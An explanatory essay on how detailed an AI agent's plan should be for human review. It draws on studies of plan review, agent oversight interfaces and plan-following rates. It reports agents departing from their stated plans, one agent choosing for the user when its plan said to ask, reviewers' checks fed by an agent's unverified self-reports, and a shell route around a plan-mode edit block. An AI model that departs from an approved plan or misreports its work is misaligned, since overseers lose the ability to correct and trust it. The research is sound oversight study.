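# How detailed should an AI agent's plan be when people must review it?

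## What does an agent's plan contain, and what does a reviewer use it for?

An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools. A large language model chooses an action, such as reading a file, running a command or querying a database, receives the result, and chooses the next one. Companies now use agents in software engineering, healthcare and customer service. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues warn in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) that agents' actions in these fields can have irreversible effects.

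Many agents can show a person a plan before they act, and these plans range from a few lines to several hundred. A longer plan gives the person more to check, but more of it rests on guesses about what the agent will find, because the agent writes it before doing any of the work. The right amount of detail depends on what the person wants the plan for.

### How plan mode works

In plan mode, an agent writes a plan and waits for a person's approval before it changes anything. This setting is now common in tools for programmers. GitHub (2026) added it to the command-line version of its Copilot agent in January 2026, describing it as one of users' most requested features. It has also spread to other work. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a plan mode for an agent that runs database commands, and Microsoft has added one to Excel.

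The sequence is much the same everywhere. The user describes a task, and the agent investigates and then writes a plan. The agent may also ask the user questions before writing the plan, as Cursor's *Plan Mode* describes for its code editor. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, investigates by reading files and running commands. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has enabled the option to skip permission checks. xAI's *Plan Mode* warns that the block in xAI's agent covers only the editing tools, so a shell command can still write to a file.

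A reviewer can approve the plan, change it or send it back. In Claude Code, a user who approves the plan can either let the agent work without routine permission prompts while a second model screens its actions, or review each edit separately. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor, or tell the agent what to change and have it keep planning. In xAI's tool, the reviewer can comment on individual lines of the plan.

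Approving a plan in Claude Code ends plan mode and puts the whole session under the permission setting the user picked. Because that setting applies to the session rather than to individual planned steps, the agent can then edit a file that the plan never mentioned.

Not every task gets a plan. OpenAI's *Best practices* for its Codex agent recommends one for work that is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. xAI advises users to skip plan mode for renames, formatting and obvious bug fixes.

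### What the plans contain

Cursor saves plans on the programmer's own machine by default, but some programmers store their plans alongside the project's code. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 public software projects for plan files and found 85, in ten projects. The files ranged from 14 to 901 lines, with a mean of 178. Of the 85 files, 54 had sections listing implementation steps, 46 had sections naming files and locations, and 40 had sections on testing.

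This is a narrow sample. One project supplied 66 of the 85 files, and a single developer contributed 67 across two projects. The team also could not tell from the files whether an agent had drafted a given plan or whether anyone had followed it. Still, the counts show that a plan for a programming agent tends to cover what to do, where to do it, and how to tell whether it worked. Many of the files lacked a section on at least one of these.

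Microsoft's Excel plans are much shorter. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) instructed their prototype's agent to write at most seven one-sentence steps and to leave out low-level implementation. They wanted users to discuss requirements and design with the agent and edit the plan easily. Users could add, remove, reorder and reword steps, or run the plan only as far as a chosen step and look at the spreadsheet before continuing.

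### One weekend, planned twice

Suppose a clinic asks an agent to move its appointment records to a new database over a weekend, while the clinic is closed, and then to delete the old copy. The agent might propose four lines:

1. Back up the old appointment database.
2. Copy the appointment records into the new database.
3. Check that the new database is complete, and switch the booking website to it.
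4. Delete the old database.

Each line here is a coarse step, meaning a step that names a result to reach without saying which actions will reach it. The agent might instead write a plan of thirty steps for the same job. Steps 11 to 15 could be:

11. Saturday, 08:00: export the table `appointments` from the database `clinic_old` to the folder `/backup`.
12. Create a table `appointments` in `clinic_new` with the same columns.
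13. Copy every row whose status is "booked" or "attended".
14. Convert all start times from local time to universal time (UTC).
15. Count the rows with those two statuses in both databases, and continue only if the counts match.

And the last five:

26. Sunday, 15:00: switch the booking website to `clinic_new`, using the account `web_admin`.
27. Make a test booking and cancel it.
28. Sunday, 18:00: delete `clinic_old`.
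29. Delete the export in `/backup`.
30. Email a summary to the clinic manager.

A reviewer who reads the four lines can see that the agent will delete something after checking the copy. They can object that nobody at the clinic will have used the new database before the deletion, and ask for a week's delay. But they can't tell what "complete" means or what will happen to the backup, which most readers would probably assume the agent keeps.

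The long version contains two mistakes that a reviewer could not see in the short one. Step 13 leaves out cancelled and missed appointments, which the clinic may need when a patient disputes a bill. The count in step 15 would not reveal the gap, because it covers only the two statuses the agent copied. Step 29 then removes the backup, so by Sunday evening no copy of the missing rows is left. A reviewer who knows how the clinic works could catch both mistakes if they read as far as step 29.

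A careful reader of either version would still miss some problems. For example, a separate program that sends text-message reminders might still read from `clinic_old` without the agent having found it. A programmer interviewed for *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a paper on a plan-review system, described a similar case, in which a plan was impossible because of a network constraint documented only in another team's wiki. If the old database already stores universal time, the conversion in step 14 will shift every appointment. The detailed plan lets a reviewer ask about this, but someone has to check the data to find out. And if the counts in step 15 don't match on Saturday, the remaining fifteen steps won't happen as planned that weekend.

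### Four ways to be detailed

Calling the second plan "more detailed" than the first groups together several properties that can vary separately.

A plan's granularity usually means both how finely it divides the work into steps and how much each step specifies. Copying the records is one line in the short plan and several steps in the long one. A step can also specify more, for example by naming `clinic_old` instead of "the old database" or by giving a time and an account for the website switch.

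A numbered list puts every step in sequence, even steps that could happen in any order. The agent could safely create the empty table in step 12 before making the export in step 11, but it must copy the old database before deleting it, or the data would be lost. A plan that fixes the order of steps only where it matters is called a partial-order plan.

The planning horizon is how far ahead the plan reaches, in steps or in time. Both clinic plans reach Sunday evening. If the agent had written the first fifteen steps in full and stopped at the row count, its plan would have had fine granularity and a short horizon. The agent could also have kept the four lines and added details only to the last one, specifying the database, the time and the condition.

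A plan's length is a poor measure of its detail. A 901-line plan may be long because it divides the work into small steps, extends far into the future, or explains a few choices at length, and each of these would affect a reviewer differently.

### Forecast, instruction and record

People use the same plan for at least three purposes, and the purposes call for different kinds of detail.

A plan is a forecast of what the agent will do. The reviewer reads it to object in time, so it should be specific wherever they might object. But a forecast is useful only to the extent that it comes true, and a more specific one can be wrong in more ways. "Copy every row whose status is 'booked' or 'attended'" becomes false if the agent finds a third status and decides to include it, while "Copy the appointment records" remains true whichever method the agent uses. The risk grows with the number of steps.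 If each of thirty steps had a 98 percent chance of going exactly as written, independently of the others, the whole plan would do so only about 55 percent of the time. Real steps are not independent, and many departures from a plan are harmless or even improvements, but a reviewer who approved the plan as a forecast will not know in advance which ones.

A plan is also an instruction to the agent, which reads it back when it starts work. Felder and colleagues describe a plan as a detailed prompt that the agent derives from the user's original request, so it should settle whatever the agent might otherwise decide badly. An early 2026 version of OpenAI's *plan prompt*, the text that directs Codex in plan mode, calls for a plan that is "decision complete", meaning that whoever implements it has no decisions left to make. Such a plan gives a person a lot to read, and Baumann, of OpenAI, co-wrote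 a change under which Codex would first show a summary of three to five bullet points and draft the long plan only after the user approved the summary.

Finally, an approved plan is a record of what the person allowed. Anthropic's *Plan mode* course page recommends that organisations log the plan, its revisions and who accepted it, and send changes they class as higher risk to a senior engineer. A record needs exact wording about the limits of the permission and hardly any elsewhere. Nobody will later dispute whether the agent was allowed to create an empty table, but if the backup is gone on Monday, the clinic will want to know whether anyone agreed to delete it. The four-line plan leaves this unclear, since "delete the old database" might or might not include its backup. With the thirty-step plan, the reviewer did agree to it by accepting step 29, even if they never noticed that step.

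Reviewers can easily confuse one use of a plan with another. One programmer told Felder and colleagues that they barely reviewed finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". That treats a forecast as a report of what happened. Others in the same ten interviews were warier, and one had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the implementation.

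### Programs and directions

Researchers argued about the purpose of plans long before language models existed. Chapman recalled in *AI Magazine* that the field had assumed activity comes from making plans and executing them, until several researchers independently began to doubt this in 1985.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman was an early and influential critic of the assumption that people's actions follow from underlying plans. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985, published as a book in 1987), Suchman studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system whose designers had made that assumption. Suchman argues that plans made in advance are "necessarily vague" because they have to leave room for circumstances that nobody can foresee. On this view, people draw on a plan when deciding what to do, but the plan does not determine their actions. Suchman compares a plan to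 a map, which can omit much of the terrain because the traveller will see it.

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, turned this into an argument about machines by contrasting two views of plans. One view treats a plan as a program, which a simple mechanism carries out as written, handing control back to the planner when something goes wrong. The other treats a plan as a communication, which its user has to interpret, much as people interpret spoken directions. They objected that plans of the first kind are computationally very hard to construct, break when the world changes unexpectedly, and leave open how the executing system is to match a name in the plan to a thing in the world. Their most relevant objection here is that a mechanism with no understanding needs every detail spelled out, which no planner can do for a realistic task. A more capable mechanism can work from a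 coarser plan and decide the rest by looking at the situation it finds.

In one example, three people who did not know the area followed one sentence of directions to a subway station about three blocks away in Boston. All three found it without difficulty, although the directions did not mention a detour around a fence and named a street that had no sign near the crossing.

The example of three walkers on one route illustrates the idea but provides no measurements. The idea fits current agents well, since a language model can interpret a loose instruction and inspect a database before changing it. The four-line clinic plan might therefore be enough to instruct the agent. But the argument is about the person making the journey, and a reviewer reads the directions beforehand, without seeing what the agent will encounter. The details the agent can safely leave out of its own instructions may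 be exactly the ones the reviewer needs. The walkers could also turn back if they took a wrong street, whereas after step 29 the agent has no copy of the missing records to restore.

The view of a plan as a program still appeals to people who want to check plans. Dantas and colleagues define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), each a specific use of one of the agent's tools. A computer can test whether a plan in this form satisfies a formal rule, such as one that no deletion comes before a successful row count. A step such as "Check that the new database is complete" is too vague to test this way.

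Detail may help a reviewer find mistakes, as it could with steps 13 and 29. It may also reduce fidelity, which is how closely the plan matches what the agent then does, because the agent has to make decisions about things it has not yet seen. Both claims are plausible, but each needs its own evidence. People may not read thirty steps carefully enough to benefit from them, and agents may follow a long plan closely.

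## Do people find more mistakes when a plan is more detailed?

The closest studies did not directly test whether people find more mistakes when a plan is more detailed. In a direct test, researchers would write one plan at two levels of detail, put the same mistakes in both versions, give each version to a different group of reviewers, and count the mistakes each group caught. Instead, some studies tested whether people can tell good detailed plans from bad ones, some compared ways of displaying an agent's work, and one changed what reviewers had to do before they could accept a plan. Any answer has to be inferred from these studies together.

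*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning tool that lets reviewers change a plan's granularity by splitting a step into two or merging several into one, by hand or with a language model's help. The researchers tested it with 13 people from an industrial research lab, against a version without these operations. The study compared ways of editing a plan, and because the participants chose the granularity themselves, it can't show whether a finer plan would have helped them catch more mistakes.

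### Flawed plans that people trusted

The largest of the experiments, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), gave 248 people six everyday tasks to complete with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to those of current agents. The findings about how people read its plans are less likely to be out of date.

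The experiment had a two-by-two design. About half the participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran, and the rest had to use it as written. Within each half, some could check and correct every action during execution, while the others let the agent finish on its own.

The plans were detailed, with up to three levels of sub-steps. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan had two top-level steps, logging in and carrying out the transactions. The second step was divided into "Buy euros" and "Sell US dollars", which together had eight more lines under them, such as checking the dollar holdings and confirming the sale.

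He and colleagues chose the tasks so that three of the plans were flawed and three were correct. They rated each plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered everything and gave all the necessary details. Each participant then answered yes or no to whether they trusted that executing the plan could produce a correct outcome. The researchers scored the answers with a measure they call calibrated trust:

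- 1 if the person trusted a plan rated 5, or distrusted a plan rated below 5
- 0 otherwise

Each group's average is the share of its people whose trust matched the quality of the plan. The trust ranges below cover all four groups, and the ranges in the last column cover the two groups that could edit.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Calibrated trust | Plan rating, unedited | Average rating after editing |
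|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one top-level step | 0.11–0.27 | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 0.11–0.21 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| TV repair booking | Last step matches none of the agent's tools | 0.03–0.10 | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Alarms | None | 0.80–0.97 | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Flights | None | 0.82–0.90 | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | None | 0.75–0.85 | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

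People seem to have trusted nearly every plan, which would explain why they judged the correct plans well and the flawed ones badly. In the two groups that could not edit, where everyone judged identical plans, 79 to 97 percent of people trusted each flawed plan, and 81 to 97 percent trusted each correct one. Someone who said yes to all six plans without reading them would score 0 on the flawed plans and 1 on the correct ones, averaging 0.5. These two groups averaged 0.50 and 0.51. Across all participants, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

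The scores can count a correct prediction as wrong, because people were asked about the outcome but their answers were compared with the rating of the plan. When the agent ran with no human involvement, it got the right result on the credit card task 78 percent of the time despite the missing step, so many of the people who trusted that plan were right about the outcome. But trust in the currency plan was misplaced among people who could not edit it. Between 80 and 89 percent of them trusted it, and it never led to the right result in their groups.

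### Why the sub-steps did not expose the flaws

The flaws help explain the result. The agent took exactly one action for each top-level step. The currency plan put both transactions under one top-level step, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A person who read all the sub-steps would have found both transactions, each with its own confirmation, and might reasonably have concluded that the plan was complete. To see the problem, they had to remember the one-action rule from the tutorial and apply it to the numbering.

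The credit card plan was missing a step. The user had given only the last five digits of the card, and the agent needed to look up the rest. None of the plan's thirteen lines looks wrong, so a reader would notice the gap only by knowing that the payment tool required the full number. The plan for the repair task ended with a helpful-sounding step, sending the user the reservation number, but the agent had no tool for that. In the run that He and colleagues print, the agent submitted the repair request a second time.

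All three flaws concern how the agent turns a step into an action. Spotting them requires knowledge of the agent more than knowledge of banking or televisions, and extra lines about banking do not provide that knowledge. The same readers might have been better at spotting a wrong amount or date, but the experiment did not include such errors. They were also paid volunteers working on someone else's errands. People with their own money at stake might read more carefully, though they would probably also have less time than participants whose only job was to review.

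The detail may even have made the flawed plans more convincing. He et al. suggest that people trusted them because they were plausible, with a clear, logical structure that covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." The experiment didn't test less detailed versions of the same plans, so we don't know whether people would have been more suspicious of a two-line version.

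### Editing made good plans worse

People who could edit the plan did not judge it better, even though they had more reason to read it closely. Their calibrated trust was no higher than that of people who could not edit, and on the alarm task it was lower.

Editing also lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. It helped a little with the worst plan, where some participants split the overloaded currency step in two and success on the task rose from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. But people also changed plans that were already correct, such as the alarm plan. With that plan, the agent succeeded 95 percent of the time when nobody intervened and 75 percent when people could edit the plan but not correct its execution.

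Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. He et al. had asked for the sub-steps to include every detail an action needed, because the agent took its instructions from them. Someone who deleted a line as clutter could therefore remove information the agent needed, which is a risk of using the same text to inform a reviewer and instruct an agent. Such deletions may account for some of the damage, although He et al. do not break it down by type of edit.

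Participants who edited plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plan, than those who did not. One participant complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed in an unnecessary way". The researchers, He et al., propose letting users ask for more detail where they want it instead of showing it all at once.

### When the process looks reasonable

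Detailed lists of steps also caused trouble when people reviewed an agent's work as it happened or afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and knew something about agents.

In the opening study, people used the agent live. They could edit its plan beforehand, and the screen then listed each action with an explanation, a summary and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington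 State, which affected the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

The information was often on the screen, but people found the lists long, repetitive and hard to return to after a break. Some checked only the final answer. Others noticed something odd but did not act on it. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

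Would a summary work better? The researchers next asked 12 people, eight of them from the opening study, to judge answers that the agent had already produced. They tried three kinds of summary:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A short text explained the answer, with links to screenshots as evidence.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

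People had access to the full record of actions with all three formats. They caught wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the explanatory text and 65 percent with the specification. The specification also took the longest to use, at nearly nine minutes per answer, compared with six and a half for each of the others.

These figures come from a few dozen judgments, and each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. In their written explanations, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The flowchart made this reasoning easy because it showed a sensible sequence of actions without showing whether each one had worked.

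Except in the live study, these people were reviewing records of finished work, not plans. Unlike a plan, a record can include evidence that a reviewer can compare with the answer, such as a screenshot of the price page. If people accept a sensible-looking procedure when the evidence against it is one click away, they seem unlikely to be stricter when there is no evidence yet. This is an inference, and reviewers may instead be more alert when they must decide whether to permit an action than when they are looking back at a harmless web search.

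### More confidence, the same errors

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the matching place in the full record. Twelve new people judged finished answers with this interface and with a plain version of the record. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and aimed to spend at most five minutes on each.

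Accuracy was 73 percent with the plain record and 77 percent with the new interface, but the study had too few people for this difference to mean much. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both cases. They rejected two correct answers with the plain record and none with the new interface, which accounts for the whole gain.

Participants caught errors a little faster with the new interface, taking about 230 seconds on average compared with 271 with the old one. They also became more confident, especially when they were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 with the plain record and 4.8 with the new interface.

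The researchers suspect the green check marks beside the requirements. They had prepared these by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a check mark whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if it hadn't. Detailed plans often include steps that similarly reassure a reader that somebody will check, such as "Confirm successful euro purchase" in the currency plan or "continue only if the counts match" in the clinic's. But the clinic's count would pass even if thousands of appointments were missing.

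People's opinions are a poor guide to which display works. Participants ranked the full record above the three summaries for helping them verify an answer, but last for overall preference, evidently because they did not want to read so much detail.

### How much reading people will do

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) looked at ordinary work rather than an experiment with paid reviewers. It drew on interviews with 17 developers who used software agents heavily, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers planned with the agent, but they also set limits on it in advance, watched it work and reviewed the results. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A developer who expects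 to look at the tests later has less reason to study the plan now, which is sensible as long as the agent does nothing irreversible in between.

Even a short plan takes time to read. Kumar and colleagues tested a spreadsheet agent whose plans had at most seven one-sentence steps. They had 24 people complete one task with plan mode and a similar task without it. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a personal budget or choosing a holiday from a table of destinations. People took 10.4 minutes on average with plan mode and 8.8 without it. Only ten of them changed the first plan they saw, and only two edited its text directly, though 14 spoke well of being able to edit or rearrange the steps.

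The finished spreadsheets were much the same either way. The researchers planted no mistakes, so the study does not measure how well people catch them. The 14 people who left the first plan alone were not necessarily careless, because a plan for a personal budget may have nothing wrong with it. The study does show that a plan can make people feel in control even if they seldom use that control.

When a reviewer's attention is limited, adding detail to a plan can make them less likely to check a dangerous step. Suppose a tired reviewer properly checks up to ten lines, picked at random. They would check all of the four-line clinic plan, so they would be sure to think about the deletion of the old database. In the thirty-step plan, that deletion is in step 28, which they would have a one in three chance of checking.

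In exchange, the long plan lets them catch the faulty copying rule in step 13 and the deletion of the backup in step 29, if they check those lines. The chance of checking at least one of these steps is

1 − (20/30 × 19/29) ≈ 0.56,

which is much better than zero. But the reviewer must read both to see that no copy of the missing appointments will survive, and the chance of that is 10/30 × 9/29, or about 10 percent.

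Real reviewers look for words such as "delete" and "pay" rather than choosing lines at random, which would lead them to steps 28 and 29 and past step 13. More detail is therefore least likely to help them find mistakes in steps that look harmless, which are also the steps the agent may wrongly consider routine. A reviewer who reads every step has a chance to catch these mistakes, but spends extra time on every plan, including the many that contain no mistake.

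### Asking people to think about the plan

One remedy for skimming is to make people stop. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, people saw a short plan (six steps, except in the warm-up) and a draft that followed it. The researchers planted mistakes in three of the five plans: a wrong step in one, a missing necessary step in another, and irrelevant steps in the third. Each mistake carried through into the draft.

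Before giving their final verdict, one group of participants had to pick a step and identify what the AI had assumed in writing it. A second group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked a button to proceed.

People who had looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, and people who had considered a change or failure accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore does not establish that looking for assumptions is better than doing no exercise.

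A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the unadjusted results, although the paper describes them as consistent. In the adjusted analysis, the group that looked for assumptions gave the fewest accurate verdicts, an estimated 33 percent against 52 percent for the control group. The order of the tasks is also reversed, with the flawed outputs easier to judge than the sound ones. If the researchers had accidentally coded right answers as wrong in this analysis, that would explain both reversals, but the paper presents the figures as accuracy. Until someone resolves the conflict, the benefit of the exercise is uncertain.

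In separate interviews with 12 people, the researchers watched how they read. Five went to the draft first, four began with the plan, and three used the plan mainly for reference. The exercises led people to inspect steps they had skipped and to go back to the source material. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, they returned to one step and realised that the AI was apparently relying on information that was not in the source material. The six-step plan was detailed enough for the participant to find this problem once they had a reason to question that step.

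The agent can also ask the user questions before it writes a plan. In the spreadsheet study, participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 clarifying questions. On average, a person stated 4.1 requirements in reply to questions and only 0.7 after seeing the plan. They also had less to correct afterwards. Changes the agent had already made prompted 1.3 requirements, compared with 3.1 without plan mode. Kumar and colleagues point out that the final spreadsheets were no different, so the questions may have drawn out requirements that people would have mentioned later anyway. That delay usually doesn't matter for a spreadsheet, but at the clinic, a requirement to keep cancelled appointments would be of little use if it came up after Sunday evening.

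### Which mistakes detail can expose

A mistake in a plan can be a wrong detail, a missing step, a false premise or a gap in what the agent knows. No experiment described above compares how often people catch each kind. Ghosh and colleagues planted different kinds in different tasks, so they chose not to compare them. The cases still suggest where more detail can help.

Detail most clearly helps reviewers catch errors in specifics, such as a wrong date, amount, database or list of statuses, because they can object to these only if the plan states them. The clinic's manager could correct step 13 of the long plan if they read that far.

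Missing steps are harder to find. Reviewers who already know what steps to expect can notice an omission in a detailed plan, but they can notice it just as easily in a short one. For example, a manager who wants a week's delay before the deletion can see that the four-line plan doesn't include it. For reviewers who don't know what to expect, additional steps can hide the gap by making the plan look thorough. The credit card plan had thirteen lines, and most people trusted it even though a step was missing.

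When a plan rests on a false premise, as with the time conversion in the clinic's plan, detail helps a reviewer see what to check but doesn't show whether the premise is true. An agent that looked at the database before planning could include what it found, for example three stored times next to the same appointments in the clinic's paper diary. This would help the reviewer more than dividing the step further.

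Mistakes caused by missing context are the hardest to find in a plan, because the plan lists what the agent intends to do and the agent has not yet come across the problem. Even a very long plan would not mention the clinic's reminder program. The aquarium's residency question is a milder example. The website had a box for residents to tick, but the agent could hardly have planned for it before opening the page. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observe that many of an agent's assumptions arise at points like this, which nobody can predict during planning. Their participants valued a list of the agent's assumptions, but they received it after the work was done.

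Even a plan with none of these mistakes can lead to a bad result. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, and it called for the agent to show the user several itineraries and ask them to choose. When the agent ran on its own, it chose one itself, usually one that did not fit the request, and the task succeeded only 6 percent of the time. Across all six tasks, He and colleagues counted 717 cases in which the agent started with a top-rated plan. It still got the wrong result in 235 of them, about a third, mostly because it filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

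## How closely do agents follow the plans they state?

Reviewing a plan does little good if the agent then does something else. For a single move, agents mostly do what they announce. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em in a simulator. Wang checked separately whether each stated decision followed from the agent's reasoning and whether the agent carried it out. The agents reliably acted on their stated decisions, but those decisions followed less reliably from their reasoning. A plan, however, commits the agent to many moves at once, most of them in situations it has not yet seen.

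### Why agents depart from their plans

An agent deviates from its plan when it skips, changes or reorders a step, or takes an action the plan did not contain. Deviations can have at least three causes, all of which could occur during the clinic's weekend.

The agent may have lacked information when it planned. For example, it may find a third appointment status on Saturday that step 13 did not allow for.

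A plan that was accurate when the agent wrote it may also become outdated. For example, if a receptionist working from home books two patients just after the agent copies the rows, the counts in step 15 won't match.

The agent may instead disregard the plan. On Sunday, although nothing unexpected has happened, it switches the website over and skips the test booking in step 27. It may have judged the test unnecessary, made a mistake, or lost track of a plan it read two hundred actions earlier. The clinic would have trouble telling which of these happened.

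Missing information and a changing world are the only reasons to plan less far ahead. An agent that plans Sunday's steps on Sunday knows more than it did on Friday. But if it tends to skip test bookings, leaving them out of the plan only makes the omission harder to notice. It is better to remind the agent of the plan or use software that enforces it. We therefore can't use how often agents deviate to decide how long a plan should be unless we also know why they deviated. No study described below sorts deviations by cause, though some experiments rule out particular causes.

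### How often a whole plan holds

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, ran the same tasks under three conditions:

- With no plan, the agent worked in the usual loop, choosing one action at a time.
- With a plan as text, the agent picked a style of planning and wrote a plan, then worked in the same loop with the plan in front of it. Nothing forced it to follow the plan.
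- With an enforced plan, the agent picked a style of planning, and a program then controlled the work in that style, for example by giving out the planned steps in order.

A plan written as text is closest to how most tools implement plan mode, although no person reviewed these plans. The tasks came from four benchmarks: 134 household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), 1,341 website tasks (Mind2Web), 204 website tasks (WebArena) and 500 real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). The three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, are not among the strongest now in use.

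To score a run, a program dropped any lines of the plan that didn't describe an action, then tried to match each remaining step to one of the agent's actions by intent and target. A run counted as following the plan only if every step had a match in the planned order. Extra actions between steps were allowed, and the program did not check whether an action had worked.

One plan for cleaning a mug began with "Go to countertop" and "Take mug from countertop". The agent went to one countertop, then a second, and took the mug from there. The run matched every step of the plan, but a plan that named the first countertop would have been wrong.

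The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent followed the whole plan when it had the plan only as text, by number of steps. An asterisk marks figures based on few plans.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Up to 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
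| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0* |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma-4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
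| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0* | 0.0* |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0* |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Agents followed between 12 and 68 percent of their plans in full, depending on the model and the benchmark. The paper's abstract gives 22 to 45 percent for three of the benchmarks, a range that excludes Gemma's 12 percent on SWE-bench. In every reported combination of model and benchmark, agents followed plans of more than ten steps in full far less often than plans of up to three steps. DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena, one of the better cases, followed 84.5 percent of the shorter plans in full and 24.7 percent of the longer ones.

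The overall decline is clearer than any single figure. The 24.7 percent has a standard deviation of 17 points across three runs, and the paper's text gives different overall figures for WebArena, with all three models between 66 and 69 percent. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed on only 71, a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

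Some of the longest plans also list alternatives. One plan for heating a tomato and throwing it away gave one set of steps for a tomato in the fridge and another for a tomato on the countertop. An agent that finds the tomato in the fridge has no reason to follow the countertop steps, but it would apparently fail the test for skipping them.

### What the figures imply for a single step

Even if agents were equally reliable at every step, they would follow long plans in full less often than short ones. If an agent follows each step with probability *q*, independently of the others, it follows all *n* steps of a plan with probability *q*ⁿ. At *q* = 0.95, that is 60 percent for ten steps and 21 percent for thirty.

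The calculation also works backwards. DeepSeek-V4 kept 68.7 percent of its four- and five-step plans on WebArena. If we treat these as 4.5 steps long, the rate per step is

*q* = 0.687^(1/4.5) ≈ 0.92.

The same calculation for other lengths, using the middle of each range, gives these rates per step:

| Model and benchmark | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, WebArena | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
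| DeepSeek-V4, Mind2Web | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.6, Mind2Web | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.6, WebArena | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6, ALFWorld | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

For DeepSeek-V4 on both sets of website tasks, and for Qwen3.6 on Mind2Web, the per-step rate stayed roughly level. Their longer plans broke more often mainly because they had more steps where the agent could deviate. Qwen3.6 became less reliable per step on WebArena and ALFWorld as its plans grew, but the later steps may not be the cause. Agents probably write longer plans for harder tasks, in which every step may be less certain. Each run was also limited to 24 actions, so some may have ended before the plan did.

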